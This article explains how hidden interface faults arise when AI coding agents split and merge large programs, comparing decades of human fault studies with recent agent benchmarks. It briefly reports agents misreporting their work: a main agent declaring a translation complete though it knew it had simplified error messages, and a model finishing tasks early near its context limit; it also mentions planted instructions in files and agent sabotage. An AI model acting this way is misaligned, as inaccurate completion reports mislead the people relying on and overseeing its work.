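# Hidden faults when AI agents split and assemble large software projects

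## How agents divide a program, and what makes a failure hidden

A coding agent is an AI model that reads and edits files, runs programs and acts on the results in a loop. A single agent can write a small program alone. For a large program, several agents often each write a part, or one agent works over several sessions, and then an agent or a person joins the parts. The joined program can be wrong even if every part passed its own checks, and it can be wrong without producing an error message. Software engineers have studied such faults in human teams for decades, but most research on them in coding agents dates from 2025 and 2026.

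The model inside an agent only produces text. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (Feng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines an agent as Loop(LLM + Harness), where LLM stands for large language model. The harness is ordinary software that connects the model to files, tools and memory. In the loop, the model outputs a request for a test run, the harness runs the test and returns the results as text, and the model processes those results before outputting a request for an edit. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code are three such agents.

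The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Every file the agent reads and every tangent it explores stays in the window, which slows the agent and raises its cost, according to Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*. Osmani writes in *Long-running Agents* that even a million-token window fills up on a long job, and that the quality of the model's work drops well before the limit. An agent "sees" a file only once the file's text is in this window, so a file it has never opened has no influence on the code it writes, even if that file is on the same disk.

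A program's files are kept in a repository, a folder stored with the history of its changes. A version-control tool, usually Git, records that history and lets many workers copy the files, change them separately and merge the changes back. Many teams require a pull request, a set of changes submitted for review, before anything is merged into the shared code. Automated tests do part of the checking. Each test is a short program that runs a piece of the main program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A test for an addition function might call it with 2 and 3 and fail if the result isn't 5.

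### Three ways of dividing the work

Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code can all split a task between a main agent and sub-agents. The main agent divides the task, starts sub-agents, each with its own context window and one part of the task, and collects the results. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, compared how the three products do this. Codex starts a sub-agent from a single assignment, then keeps working while exchanging messages with it. Claude Code writes a script that sets out stages of parallel work and which stages must wait for others. Kimi Code fills one template with different assignments, launches all the sub-agents together and waits for all of them to finish. Over 1,062 runs with delegation switched on, the agents created an average of about 7 sub-agents per easy task and 16 per hard task. On the hard tasks of LoopsBench, a benchmark of long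 development jobs, Claude Code averaged 134.

Anthropic documents that an ordinary new sub-agent in Claude Code starts with its own prompt, a task message written by the main agent, the project's standing instruction files and a snapshot of the repository's Git state. It does not see the conversation between the user and the main agent, or the files that the main agent has already read. The exception is a "fork", a sub-agent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation so far. An ordinary sub-agent can open files for itself, but first it has to find out which ones matter. According to Anthropic's guide for developers, only the sub-agent's final message returns to the main agent, which therefore never sees the searches and failed attempts behind it. Sub-agents can start sub-agents of their own, by default down to three layers, and each layer passes only its own report upwards.

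Sub-agents often work in the same folder, and one may change its contents without the others seeing the change. In one run that Li and colleagues describe, two sub-agents each deleted and recreated the same temporary folder for their test files, and one then continued working with the other's files.

A main agent that delegates work may still write the program itself. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) includes runs in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had to reproduce the behaviour of an existing program. When the instructions merely permitted delegation, the main agent sent its sub-agents to probe the existing program and wrote the code itself. When the instructions asked for parallel work, it had the sub-agents write modules (separate parts of the program that call one another) and then integrated them. Two sub-agents can build on conflicting assumptions only in this second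 kind of run.

Peers sharing one repository have little or no supervision from a main agent. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a very simple version, in which sixteen agents wrote a compiler. Each agent worked on its own copy of the repository. To claim a task, it wrote a small text file into a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the later one to pick another. After finishing, the agent fetched the others' changes, merged them with its own, sent the result back and deleted its claim. The agents had no other way to communicate, and none of them supervised the whole project. A peer can read the list of claims and all the code that the others have sent back. It cannot see the unfinished work in their copies, or the reasons behind finished code unless somebody wrote them down.

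More elaborate designs let agents message each other. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature in which a lead session assigns tasks to teammates, which message one another and share a task list. Each teammate loads the project's instructions and a starting prompt from the lead, but not the lead's conversation. The task list can be wrong, because teammates sometimes fail to mark finished tasks as complete. Anthropic advises giving each teammate its own set of files, since two that edit the same file overwrite each other's work. Separate copies of the repository prevent only that kind of damage. Course slides from UT Austin, which adapt Carlini's design for students, warn, "Isolation does not fix task coupling." Two tasks are coupled when the right way to do one depends on how the other is done.

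A single agent also divides a program when the job outlasts its context window and has to continue in another session. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". The new session has the repository and whatever notes the last one left, but it doesn't have the designs the earlier session tried and rejected, or the assumptions it made. Carlini's peer agents had the same problem. Each new session started in a fresh container and spent a good deal of time reading progress files to work out the state of the project. One project can therefore combine these arrangements and lose information in several ways at once.

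The harness can instead summarise the conversation and continue from the summary, a step called compaction. A developer blogging at slhck.info (2026) used it heavily at first but then found it too opaque, because it was hard to tell on returning to a session what the summary had kept and dropped. The person in charge may then be as badly informed as the agent. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes deliberate resets, which its engineers built into the harness after finding that an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrapped up its tasks too early as it neared the limit of its context window.

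### How common divided work is

Coding agents are now ordinary tools. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, found that 90% used agents at work at least weekly in May to July 2026, and 68% daily. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), which surveyed about 1,100 people in late April, found that only 59% used agents at work at any frequency, with the same share among full-stack developers. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in who answered and in what each survey counted as an agent, since a few months of growth can hardly explain all of it.

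Neither figure measures divided work. The Stack Overflow survey comes closest. In it, 69% of respondents described their current agent workflow as a single agent, 17% used several specialised agents and 16% used overlapping or coordinated ones, so at most a third ran more than one. About four in five of those running more than one agent worked with agents daily, compared with 54% of those using a single agent.

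The true share is probably higher. Claude Code can start sub-agents without being asked, so a developer who reports using one agent may be running several, and the survey's categories leave out successive sessions. The share is also hard to measure from public code. Amplifying (2026), a small analytics site, found an agent's mark on 21% of 600 recent pull requests on GitHub in August, but such a mark does not show how many agents or sessions did the work.

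Some developers divide the work by hand and run several agent sessions side by side. *ParallelPilot* (Hosn, 2026) tested a planning and monitoring tool for them. With the tool, 16 participants completed 63% more tickets in short coding tasks and supervised one more agent at peak, on average. Neither their sense of control nor their perceived success in redirecting the agents improved significantly.

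### Visible and hidden failures

Many divided jobs fail visibly, meaning that some check or error message shows that something is wrong. Broken builds and missing files are examples. In another case, Li and colleagues followed Kimi Code as it rebuilt seqtk, a command-line tool for processing biological sequences. The main agent wrote the common code and then, 17.5 minutes into a 40-minute run, handed 22 commands to 20 sub-agents. It assumed the sub-agents had two hours and waited for all of them to finish, but 18 were still unfinished at the deadline. The program built successfully, but running its `seq` command produced the message "unrecognized command", and the program passed only 92 of the benchmark's 440 tests.

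A hidden failure is a fault that no check catches before the work is accepted. Whether a bug is hidden therefore depends on which checks a team runs, and one team's tests can reveal a bug that another team's tests miss.

Suppose an online shop sells a mug for $19.99. One agent writes the price module, which returns the price in cents, as the whole number 1999. Another agent writes the checkout module, which takes a price in dollars, 19.99, and charges it to the customer's card. Neither agent has the other's module, so each writes a stand-in for it (a mock or stub). The price agent's stand-in checkout takes 1999 and shows $19.99, and the checkout agent's stand-in price module returns 19.99, so both sets of tests pass. When the real modules run together, the checkout treats 1999 as dollars and charges the customer $1,999.00.

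Nothing reports the error. The two modules are in different files, so Git merges them without a conflict. Many programming languages accept either 1999 or 19.99 where the code calls for a number, so the program builds and runs. Each module passes its own tests, and someone who read only one module would find no mistake. The fault is in the interface, which is everything one part of a program relies on in another: names, types, units, errors, the order of calls, and side effects. More tests of the same kind would not help, because each stand-in repeats the assumption of the agent that wrote it.

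All three ways of dividing the work can produce the mispriced mug. The user may have told the main agent that prices are in cents, but the main agent may leave the unit out of the checkout assignment. It then receives two accurate reports that all tests pass. Peer agents could read each other's code, but the price module may still be unfinished in another agent's copy when the checkout agent needs it. A later session may find a note that the price module is done, with no unit given.

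Something close to this happened when Kimi Code rebuilt a Python package called python-fsutil, in one of the runs that Li and colleagues examined. The sub-agent responsible for file permissions wrote a function that returned an integer, but the sub-agent writing the tests expected text such as "755", a common notation for access rights. Other tests assumed that the functions they called took different inputs than they actually did. The first joint test run produced nine failures, and the main agent had to reconcile the code with the tests. The permissions tests exposed the mismatch because they called the real code. They would have passed if they had used a stand-in that returned "755".

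The overcharged mug is an accidental fault. The same line of code would be sabotage if an agent wrote it to do harm, or if an attacker steered the agent into writing it. Anthropic warns, for instance, that files and web pages a sub-agent reads can carry instructions aimed at the main agent. A reviewer may not be able to tell accident from sabotage by the code alone, but the difference matters for checking. Accidents happen wherever two assumptions diverge, so a broad enough set of joint tests will find some of them, whereas a saboteur who knows the tests can choose a place they do not cover.

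## Where faults arise when people build large systems

To study faults in software built by human teams, researchers read error reports or question the programmers who made the repairs, then sort the faults by type and cause. Several of these studies distinguish interface faults from implementation faults. An interface fault involves structures that a module uses but that lie outside it, as with the mispriced mug. An implementation fault lies wholly inside one module, such as a wrong formula in the price module. Perry (2010) defends this distinction in *Where Do Most Software Flaws Come From?*, arguing that separating interfaces from implementations is one of the most useful ways to manage a large program's complexity.

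### Two early counts

In *Software Errors and Complexity* (1982), Basili and Perricone studied a program of about 90,000 lines, mostly Fortran, for planning satellite missions. From August 1977 to May 1980, the programmers filled in a form for each change they made, and the project's supervisor checked and signed it. The researchers sorted 215 errors, spread over 96 of the program's 370 modules, into five classes. Interface errors were the largest class at 39%, followed by computation (19%), control flow (16%), data (14%) and initialisation (11%). A typical interface error was a wrong call to a subroutine, or a wrong declaration of memory that several modules shared.

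Basili and Perricone found that 89% of errors needed a change to only one module, counting repeated instances of one mistake as a single error. They took this as a sign that the modules depended little on one another. But a programmer may have to understand two modules to change one. The checkout agent could fix the mug's price by dividing by 100, but finding that fix required knowing that the other module used cents.

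Modules with up to 50 executable lines had 16.0 errors per thousand lines, compared with 6.4 for those with more than 200. Basili and Perricone favour the explanation that interface errors are spread about equally across modules, so short ones have more of them per line. If so, cutting a program into more pieces creates more places for interface faults. They also suggest that programmers took more care over the large modules, or that the large modules still held undiscovered errors.

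The 39% figure is uncertain because the researchers defined their five classes only roughly, and they acknowledge that another analyst might have sorted the errors differently. They also didn't interview the programmers, whose forms could be wrong about causes. When the researchers reviewed the forms, the share of errors attributed to an earlier faulty repair rose from 2% to 6%. The programmers had probably missed the connection because the earlier repair was months old or someone else had made it.

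Perry and Evangelist reported a much higher share, 68%, for a large real-time system, which must respond within set time limits. They published their first results in 1985 and completed the analysis in 1987 in *An Empirical Study of Software Interface Faults*. They counted every fault equally, however long it took to repair.

### One release of a million-line system

*Software Faults in Evolving a Large, Real-Time System* (Perry and Stieg, 1992) gives the fullest account. It studies one release of an AT&T system with at least a million lines of C, running on many machines in several locations. About 15 to 20% of the code was new in that release, and other releases were in progress at the same time. The company logged each problem found in testing as a modification request. After the release, Perry and Stieg sent a questionnaire to the developer responsible for each request when it closed.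 The first survey covered all the requests, and the second asked in more depth about design and coding faults. Developers returned about 68% of the questionnaires in each survey.

In the second survey, respondents chose one of 22 types for each fault, along with its underlying cause and the best means of prevention. Perry and Stieg then divided the 22 types into interface and implementation faults. Interface faults made up 49% of the faults. They were about as hard to find as implementation faults but took longer to fix. The researchers grouped repair times into four bands, which they counted as 1, 3, 15 and 30 days. By this measure, interface faults accounted for 56% of the repair effort. An "unexpected dependency" on another part of the system took an average of 7.9 days to fix, while a fault in low-level logic took 2.5.

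Perry and Stieg's figure of 79.6% for the share of interface faults among those traced to omitted or incomplete requirements is probably a mistake. Their cross-tabulation of fault types against causes gives about 55%. The same calculation reproduces their published split for each of the other nine causes to within a percentage point, so the error is probably in this one entry. The error would matter little, since omitted or incomplete requirements caused only 5.4% of the faults. Omitted or incomplete design caused 25.2%, split almost evenly between interface faults and faults inside modules. Missing information was a major cause of faults in this system, but it caused them about as often inside modules as between them.

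Testers found most of the requirements, design and coding faults in system test, when they ran the whole system in a laboratory. Capability test, which exercised isolated portions, came second. Perry and Stieg caution that system test was also when people looked hardest. But the tracking system began to record faults only after three to fifteen colleagues had reviewed each design, three to five had reviewed the code, and developers had run low-level tests on each unit before integration. The survey therefore describes faults that the checks on separate parts had missed, much as in the mug example.

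When asked what would have prevented each fault, developers most often chose application walk-throughs (24.5%), in which people informally trace how the program's processes and data affect one another. An expert to consult or clear documentation came second (15.7%), and enforcement of coding guidelines came third (13.3%). Only 7.2% chose formal interface specifications, which define in precise notation what each module provides and requires. This figure may understate their value, because developers tended to name formal methods for the faults that took longest to fix. For faults of "interface complexity", the second most common type, 18% chose formal interface specifications and 26% chose walk-throughs.

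Respondents gave all of these answers from memory, one to nine months after the repair, and management did not allow the answers to be checked. The researchers also had a stake in the result. Perry was developing Inscape, a set of tools for managing interfaces, and according to the paper, one of the study's main purposes was to show the importance of such tools. However, Perry and Stieg published a lower share than the 68% that Perry had reported before.

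### Why the shares differ

By contrast, *Persistent Software Errors* (Glass, 1981) attributed at most four of 200 late errors to "interface mismatch". Glass took the 100 most recent error reports from each of two operational systems for military aircraft, on the assumption that errors found so late had escaped earlier checks. One system had about half a million instructions and 150 programmers at its peak, and the other had 100,000 instructions and 30 programmers. The largest category, with 60 errors, was omitted logic, meaning code too simple for the problem. For example, a condition might test one flag where it needed to test two, or a routine might finish without resetting a variable.

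| Study | Software | Faults counted | Interface share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basili and Perricone | Satellite planning, 90,000 lines | Errors from coding through to maintenance | 39% |
| Perry and Evangelist | Large real-time system | Faults in development and later changes | 68% |
| Perry and Stieg | AT&T system, at least a million lines | Design and coding faults found in testing one release | 49% (56% by repair effort) |
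| Glass | Two military aircraft systems | 200 errors in operational software | 2% or less |

Differences in how the studies classify faults explain part of the spread. Glass formed the categories while reading the reports, and several of them overlap with what the other researchers call interface faults. One category covers shared data that a parallel task changes at an unexpected moment. Another covers software that conflicts with its documentation, such as a manual that asks for inches when the program assumes centimetres. The result of the AT&T survey also depends on classification. Perry and Stieg counted faults in error handling, resource allocation and data structures as interface faults. Counting these as implementation faults would lower the interface share from 49% to 41%. They counted "design/code complexity" and "other" as implementation faults, and counting those as interface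 faults instead would raise the share from 49% to 63%.

The proportion of interface faults also depends on the phase of the project in which faults are counted. Reviews and unit tests remove many implementation faults before system testing starts, so a count that begins there should contain a larger proportion of interface faults. Joint testing then exposes many of the interface faults, which may be why so few remained among Glass's late errors. Nobody has separated this effect from the differences in definition. The three higher figures suggest that roughly one third to two thirds of the faults recorded in large systems are interface faults, but they do not provide a rate that can be applied to coding agents.

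### Faults between teams

Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, studied 87 safety-related software errors from the Voyager spacecraft and 122 from Galileo, all found during integration and system testing. For each one, Lutz identified the fault in the program, the human error that led to it, and the weakness in the development process that made the human error likely. About half of the faults were behavioural, meaning that the software did something other than what the requirements called for. Interface faults, a separate group, came overwhelmingly from poor communication between a development team and outsiders, often systems engineers, and rarely from poor communication within a team.

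Often people had not identified or understood the interface. Programmers worked from wrong assumptions about how the hardware behaved because nobody had documented it or passed the information on. Lutz recommends formal specifications, but also more informal contact between teams, so that a project can "modularize responsibility in a development project without modularizing communication". The method's weak point is its third step, because an analyst working backwards from an error report can nearly always find some communication that would have prevented the error, and projects have no comparable record of the times when teams failed to communicate and no harm followed.

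The best-known accident of this kind destroyed NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999. Small thruster firings pushed the spacecraft slightly off course during its flight, and the navigators had to allow for them. A ground program called SM_FORCES tracked the firings and, according to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, wrote their effects to a file. The navigators' software used this file to calculate the trajectory. The project's interface specification required the file to give impulse in newton-seconds, but SM_FORCES wrote it in pound-force seconds. One pound-force second is about 4.45 newton-seconds, so the navigation software underestimated the effect of each firing by that factor.

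Both programs ran, and the numbers looked plausible. The small errors added up over the months of flight, and the spacecraft approached Mars far too low. Investigators later estimated its closest approach at about 57 kilometres, below the 80-kilometre minimum considered survivable. It passed behind the planet during its engine burn, as planned, and never regained contact.

Here the interface specification stated the unit, but according to a NASA safety message about the accident (2009), neither the programmers of SM_FORCES nor its testers used the specification properly. The investigation board found no evidence of complete end-to-end testing. It also found, as quoted in Dr. Dobb's, that the project either did not complete its checks of particular ground interfaces or did not do them rigorously enough. SM_FORCES would have passed a test on its own with expected values in pound-force seconds,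 but comparing one output file with a thruster firing of known strength would have exposed the factor of 4.45.

Several anomalies during the flight also pointed to a problem in the software. NASA concludes that the operations team missed the chance to correct the error because it did not fully understand the spacecraft's design and its groups communicated badly. The board's first report listed eight contributing factors, including inconsistent communication and training, according to a NASA release carried by SpaceNews. Edward Weiler, then NASA's head of space science, blamed missing checks and the agency's failure to detect the error, rather than the error itself, in a statement reproduced in SpaceRef's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*.

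### Faults between companies

Documentation does not remove interface faults even when a company's business depends on it. Aué, Aniche and colleagues (2018), in *An Exploratory Study on Faults in Web API Integration*, studied Adyen, which processes payments for shops. The shops' programs send requests to Adyen's web API, the set of requests that its servers accept. A request to start a payment can have up to 35 parameters and can fail with at least 34 error messages. The researchers analysed 2.43 million error responses, which were logged over 28 days and affected 1,464 customers. They read the source code and talked to developers until they could explain the common errors, and identified 69 distinct faults in 11 groups. They attributed 39 of the faults to the customers' programs or settings.

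The ranking of causes depends on whether one counts error responses or affected customers. Requests that the customer's program sent more than once produced 36% of the error responses but affected only 12% of customers. Invalid data in a request produced at most 10.5% of the responses but affected between 24% and 62% of customers. The ranges are wide because many error messages had several possible causes. For example, "Unsupported currency specified" turned out to mean that a value was missing, so a programmer who trusted the message would look in the wrong place.

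Aué and colleagues also surveyed 40 developers who had connected programs to web APIs, most of which belonged to other companies. Official documentation was their main source of information, and 74% used it often or very often. Of the 18 who suggested ways to prevent problems, 13 asked for better documentation. Of the 29 who described how they detected problems, 23 said that end users had found some, while only 9 said that integration tests had. This is a poor result for the tests, though the sample is small and self-selected.

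Every fault in the Adyen logs came from a request the server had rejected. If a shop's program sent a valid but wrong amount, the server could accept it, and no error response would enter the data. The study therefore misses faults like the mispriced mug.

### Does the program copy the organisation?

In 1968 the programmer Melvin Conway offered a general reason why faults arise between teams. He argued in *How Do Committees Invent?* that when an organisation designs a system, the design will copy the organisation's own lines of communication. When two parts of a system have to work together, their designers have to agree on an interface. If they cannot talk, they will leave the interface out, get it wrong, or arrange the design so that they don't need one. In one of his examples, an organisation assigned five people to write one compiler and three to write another. The first compiler ran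 in five phases and the second in three.

This is now called Conway's law, though it began as an argument with a few anecdotes. It implies that a manager settles part of the design by dividing the staff, perhaps before anyone understands the problem. In 1972, Parnas proposed choosing modules so that each hides a decision likely to change, which would leave teams with less to agree on.

Cataldo, Wagstrom, Herbsleb and Carley tested a consequence of the idea in *Identification of Coordination Requirements* (2006), using three years of records from a data-storage company with 114 developers in eight teams at three sites. Table A recorded which developers had changed which files, and table D recorded which files developers had changed together as part of the same piece of work. Multiplying the tables as A × D × Aᵀ, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped, gives a score for each pair of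 developers. A pair scores above zero, meaning the two needed to coordinate, if one of them changed a file that tended to change along with a file the other had worked on.

The researchers then looked for signs that the pairs who needed to coordinate had done so, such as belonging to the same team, working at the same site, commenting on the same change request or chatting online. They called the share of these pairs with such a link "congruence". If fifteen of twenty pairs had a link, congruence would be 0.75. Developers completed change requests faster when congruence was higher.

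Later work went beyond speed to examine faults. In *Software Dependencies, Work Dependencies, and Their Impact on Failures* (2009), Cataldo, Mockus, Roberts and Herbsleb studied systems from two companies. They found that a file's history of changing together with other files predicted failures better than the calls and data references visible in its code. In *Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures* (2013), Cataldo and Herbsleb reported that gaps between needed and actual coordination were associated with more failures. The 2009 result shows that two files can depend on each other without either one referring to the other. The evidence for such a dependency accumulates only after people have changed both files many times, so it isn't available to anyone dividing up a new program.

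These findings are correlations from a few commercial projects. Hard tasks may involve more people and also produce more faults, and statistical controls can remove only part of that effect. The findings indicate that projects suffer when communication does not match the dependencies in the code, but they do not test Conway's broader claim that the code takes the shape of the organisation.

### What should carry over to agents

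Missing information is the cause most likely to recur when AI agents build software. In Perry and Stieg's survey, omitted or incomplete design, omitted or incomplete requirements, and lack of knowledge together caused 48% of the design and coding faults. A new sub-agent or session is much like a developer who has just joined a project with an incomplete design document. It may be worse off, since the developer can learn from colleagues over the following months.

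Faults from concurrent work should also carry over to AI agents, because peer agents such as Carlini's work under the same conditions as people, but at a faster pace. Two of the survey's fault types, poor coordination of changes and unexpected dependencies on work in other releases, describe such faults and together made up 9% of all faults. Giving people separate copies of the code does not solve the problem. Brun and colleagues found that edits which a version-control tool merges without reporting a conflict can still break a program's build or its tests.

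Fatigue and rivalry are harder to judge because none of these studies measured them. It is reasonable to expect fewer such faults from agents, since a model does not tire over a working day and sub-agents have no departments to defend, but this evidence does not show how many of these faults people cause. There is evidence about deadline pressure. Developers said they had submitted 6.8% of the faulty changes "under duress", knowing that they were wrong, and 63% of those were interface faults. Agents also work under limits, such as the context window that led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to finish tasks early.

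Slow communication should be less of a problem for agents. An agent can read a shared file or, in some designs, message another agent within seconds, while Voyager's programmers may have had to find the right engineer and wait for an answer. Agents running the same model may also guess the same unit or format more often than two people would, though the shared guess could be wrong. But fast messages help only when an agent has a reason to send one, and the checkout agent that assumes dollars doesn't know it needs to ask. Perry and Stieg attributed 17.8% of the faults they studied to "lack of knowledge", which they defined as something the developer "did not know that I needed to know".

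## Deciding whether and where to split the work

Whoever divides a program also decides which facts two agents must agree on. In the mug example, the boundary ran between prices and checkout, and both sides needed to know the unit of money. A different boundary could have kept the choice of unit inside one module.

### Parnas's rule

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) proposed starting with a list of difficult design decisions and decisions that are likely to change. Each module then hides one of these decisions from the other modules, which Parnas called "information hiding". A module in this sense is a job for one worker, whatever form its code takes.

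The paper compares two designs for a small indexing program. The program reads lines of text, rotates each line by repeatedly moving its first word to the end, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. For the line "split the work", the rotations include "the work split" and "work split the". The conventional design has a module for each processing step (input, rotation, sorting and output), plus a controller. The modules pass tables to one another, so their programmers all need to know how those tables are laid out. In Parnas's design, a line-storage module keeps the text, and other modules call it to get a character by line, word and position. Only the line-storage module depends on how the computer stores the text.

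| Decision that changes | Modules affected when the split follows the steps | Modules affected in Parnas's design |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all lines in memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Packing four characters into one memory word | Every module | Line storage |
| Keeping an index of the rotations instead of their text | Rotation, sorting, output | Rotation |
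| Sorting the whole list at once | Sorting, output | Sorting |

The two designs could produce identical running programs, but they differ in what the programmers must settle before they can work separately. In the first design, they must agree on the table layouts, which affect every module's speed. In the second, they mostly need to agree on function names and the number and types of their inputs, so separate work can begin much earlier.

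Parnas supports the rule with argument, this example, a shorter one about a translator for a programming notation, and experience from student projects, but gives no fault counts. Names and types wouldn't have prevented the mug fault, since both prices are numbers. The rule would have helped only if the designer had listed "how the program represents money" as a decision and given it to one module that both the price and checkout agents had to use. A designer can easily miss an item on such a list. Parnas admits that he made a design error in the second design by specifying a particular order for the rotation module's output for no good reason.

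Splitting by file is simpler and keeps two agents from overwriting each other's work. But it can also give different agents code that depends on the same decision, as it did in the shop.

### How agreement gets harder with more parts

A program split into n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of parts, so six parts have 15 pairs and twelve have 66. Suppose each pair has a 0.98 probability of agreeing on everything it shares, independently of the other pairs. The probability that all the pairs agree is then 0.98¹⁵, or about 0.74, for six parts and 0.98⁶⁶, or about 0.26, for twelve. To keep that probability at 0.74 with twelve parts, each pair would need a probability of agreeing of about 0.995.

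Real projects differ from this model in several ways. Most pairs of parts share nothing. If eleven parts depend only on a twelfth, there are just 11 links, and the probability that all of them hold is 0.80, which is higher than for six parts that all depend on one another. Links also differ in strength, since two modules may share a single function or a data structure with fifty fields. Disagreements are not independent either. One wrong definition in a common module can break many links at once, and agents running the same model may happen to make the same guess. Both effects make it more likely that every pair agrees than multiplying the probabilities would imply, but the first also makes failures more widespread when they occur. Finally, counting pairs leaves out faults that appear only when three or more parts interact. The 0.98 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured this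 probability for coding agents.

The practical lesson is to reduce the number and strength of the links between agents, which matters more than the number of agents.

### Grouping files that depend on each other

*When Parallelism Pays Off* (Yang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a formula. It scores a division P of a project's files by T(P) = W(P) + α·C(P), where lower is better. W(P) is the length of the longest chain of work that must be done in order, C(P) is the total strength of the dependencies between different agents' files, and the constant α sets the weight of C(P) relative to W(P). Splitting the files into smaller groups tends to shorten the chain but leaves more dependencies between agents.

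The Co-Coder system first has a model write a plan that lists each file's functions and imports. It then assigns two kinds of hub files separately. A file that many others use, such as a list of shared constants, gets its own agent. Files that use many others, such as the program's entry point, go to a single integration agent. An algorithm groups the remaining files so that strongly connected ones stay together. An agent starts a file only when the files it depends on are ready.

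Yang and colleagues tested Co-Coder on 18 Python projects with an average of about 12 files and 2,400 lines. All the agents used GPT-5 mini, a small, older model. A single agent passed 20.1% of the tests at an average cost of $1.03. One agent per file passed 23.3% at $1.65, and the researchers report that these agents often used inconsistent types across files. Co-Coder passed 34.1% at $0.67. Its advantage over the single agent was larger in projects with more dependencies per file (a correlation of 0.65 across 16 projects).

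This comparison favours grouping by dependency over splitting by file, but Co-Coder also controls the order of the work, so grouping may not explain the whole difference. The plan can also miss dependencies because it records only names and imports. Two files can share an assumption about dollars without sharing a name or an import, which fits Cataldo and colleagues' finding that files can depend on each other without any visible reference.

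A dependency graph doesn't guarantee that the important work gets done. In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026), a manager agent drew such a graph, kept strongly connected files with one worker, and handed out tasks as their dependencies became ready. In one run on a library called minitorch, the manager never assigned `autodiff.py`, a file on which many tests depended, and the result passed 8.7% of the tests. In another run, it assigned the file and the result passed 34.3%. A single agent working alone left the file incomplete and passed 17.4%.

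Across a set of Python libraries, Geng and Neubig's system with Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the average score from 53.1% to 59.1% with four workers, at more than four times the cost. Four workers did better than either two or eight. Geng and Neubig attribute the drop at eight to tasks that were too small and closely related, and to a manager with too much to track.

### What three coding agents gained from sub-agents

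The largest comparison so far of agents working with and without sub-agents had mixed results. Li and colleagues gave 354 tasks to Codex (using GPT-5.4), Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) and Kimi Code (Kimi K3). Each agent attempted every task once with sub-agents and once without, using the same model, prompt and time limit both times, for 2,124 runs in all.

A hundred tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes one issue in an existing project. The other tasks were longer. In RepoZero the agent translates code into another programming language, in NL2Repo it builds a Python library from a written description, and in ProgramBench it builds a copy of a command-line program. LoopsBench has the longest tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent fully solved, without and then with sub-agents.

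| Benchmark | Tasks | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 100 | 71.0 → 71.0 | 83.0 → 59.0 | 77.0 → 59.0 |
| RepoZero | 150 | 40.0 → 40.7 | 42.7 → 26.7 | 37.3 → 38.7 |
| NL2Repo | 26 | 34.6 → 57.7 | 57.7 → 65.4 | 57.7 → 46.2 |
| ProgramBench | 50 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| LoopsBench | 28 | 21.4 → 25.0 | 7.1 → 21.4 | 25.0 → 25.0 |

Claude Code's success rate on LoopsBench tripled with sub-agents, but only from two solved tasks to six. It solved four tasks only with sub-agents and none only without them, so chance could explain the gain (exact test, p = 0.125). The evidence for its loss on SWE-bench Verified is much stronger, with 29 tasks solved only without sub-agents and five only with them. Codex solved 71 SWE-bench Verified tasks in each mode, but nine of the 71 were different, which shows how much single runs vary.

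Of the 354 tasks, Claude Code solved 164 without sub-agents and 122 with them. Kimi Code fell from 155 to 136, and Codex rose from 146 to 154. Only the two declines are statistically significant. The share of tests passed, which also gives credit for partly working programs, suggests that the effect of sub-agents depends on program size. Averaged over the three agents, sub-agents lowered this share by 8.3 percentage points on RepoZero, which has the smallest programs of the four longer benchmarks, and raised it by 4.3 points on LoopsBench.

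Sub-agents also raised token use to between 1.41 and 3.31 times that of a single agent. Codex used 24.1 million tokens per solved task with sub-agents and 7.7 million without. Average running time rose in 14 of the 15 combinations of agent and benchmark. Sub-agents cut the running time by at least a fifth in only 46 of the 366 cases that an agent solved both with and without them.

### How the divided runs went wrong

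Li and colleagues then had two annotators read each of the 1,062 runs with sub-agents enabled, alongside the matching run without them. The annotators found 804 instances of coordination failure in 650 runs and sorted them into 28 patterns, 13 types and four classes.

| Class | Instances | Types |
|---|---|---|
| Task orchestration | 229 (28.5%) | Unbalanced workload (166); parallel work while the essential task waits (47); work with no owner (16) |
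| Execution governance | 233 (29.0%) | Work started, stopped or collected at the wrong time (166); failed work not recovered (42); progress not monitored (25) |
| Global context management | 75 (9.3%) | Retries without earlier progress (25); missing requirements (23); completion declared without full checks (18); no agreed interface (5); poor handoffs (4) |
| Shared state and merge | 267 (33.2%) | Conflicting writes (213); contaminated shared environment (54) |

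Task orchestration covers mistakes in dividing the work. When Kimi Code rebuilt a Python package called verifiers, the main agent assigned the parsers, utilities, documentation, example environments and a mock client to five sub-agents but left the core module, `verifiers/envs`, unassigned. One sub-agent reported that the missing classes prevented a full test, but the delivered package still lacked them and passed no official tests.

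Execution governance concerns what the main agent does after handing out the work. It failed in the seqtk run, where the main agent waited for sub-agents until the deadline. In a smaller failure during a translation task, Claude Code's main agent asked a sub-agent to look for inputs that would break the program's argument handling, but a rate limit interrupted the search. The main agent neither restarted the search nor took it over, and the finished program failed one of 148 tests.

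The third class, global context management, includes the python-fsutil mismatch over file permissions. In another run, Kimi Code had four sub-agents translate separate modules of the bidict package. After joining the modules, the main agent compared the program's normal output and exit codes with the original's, but not its error messages. It declared the job complete even though it knew it had simplified some of those messages.

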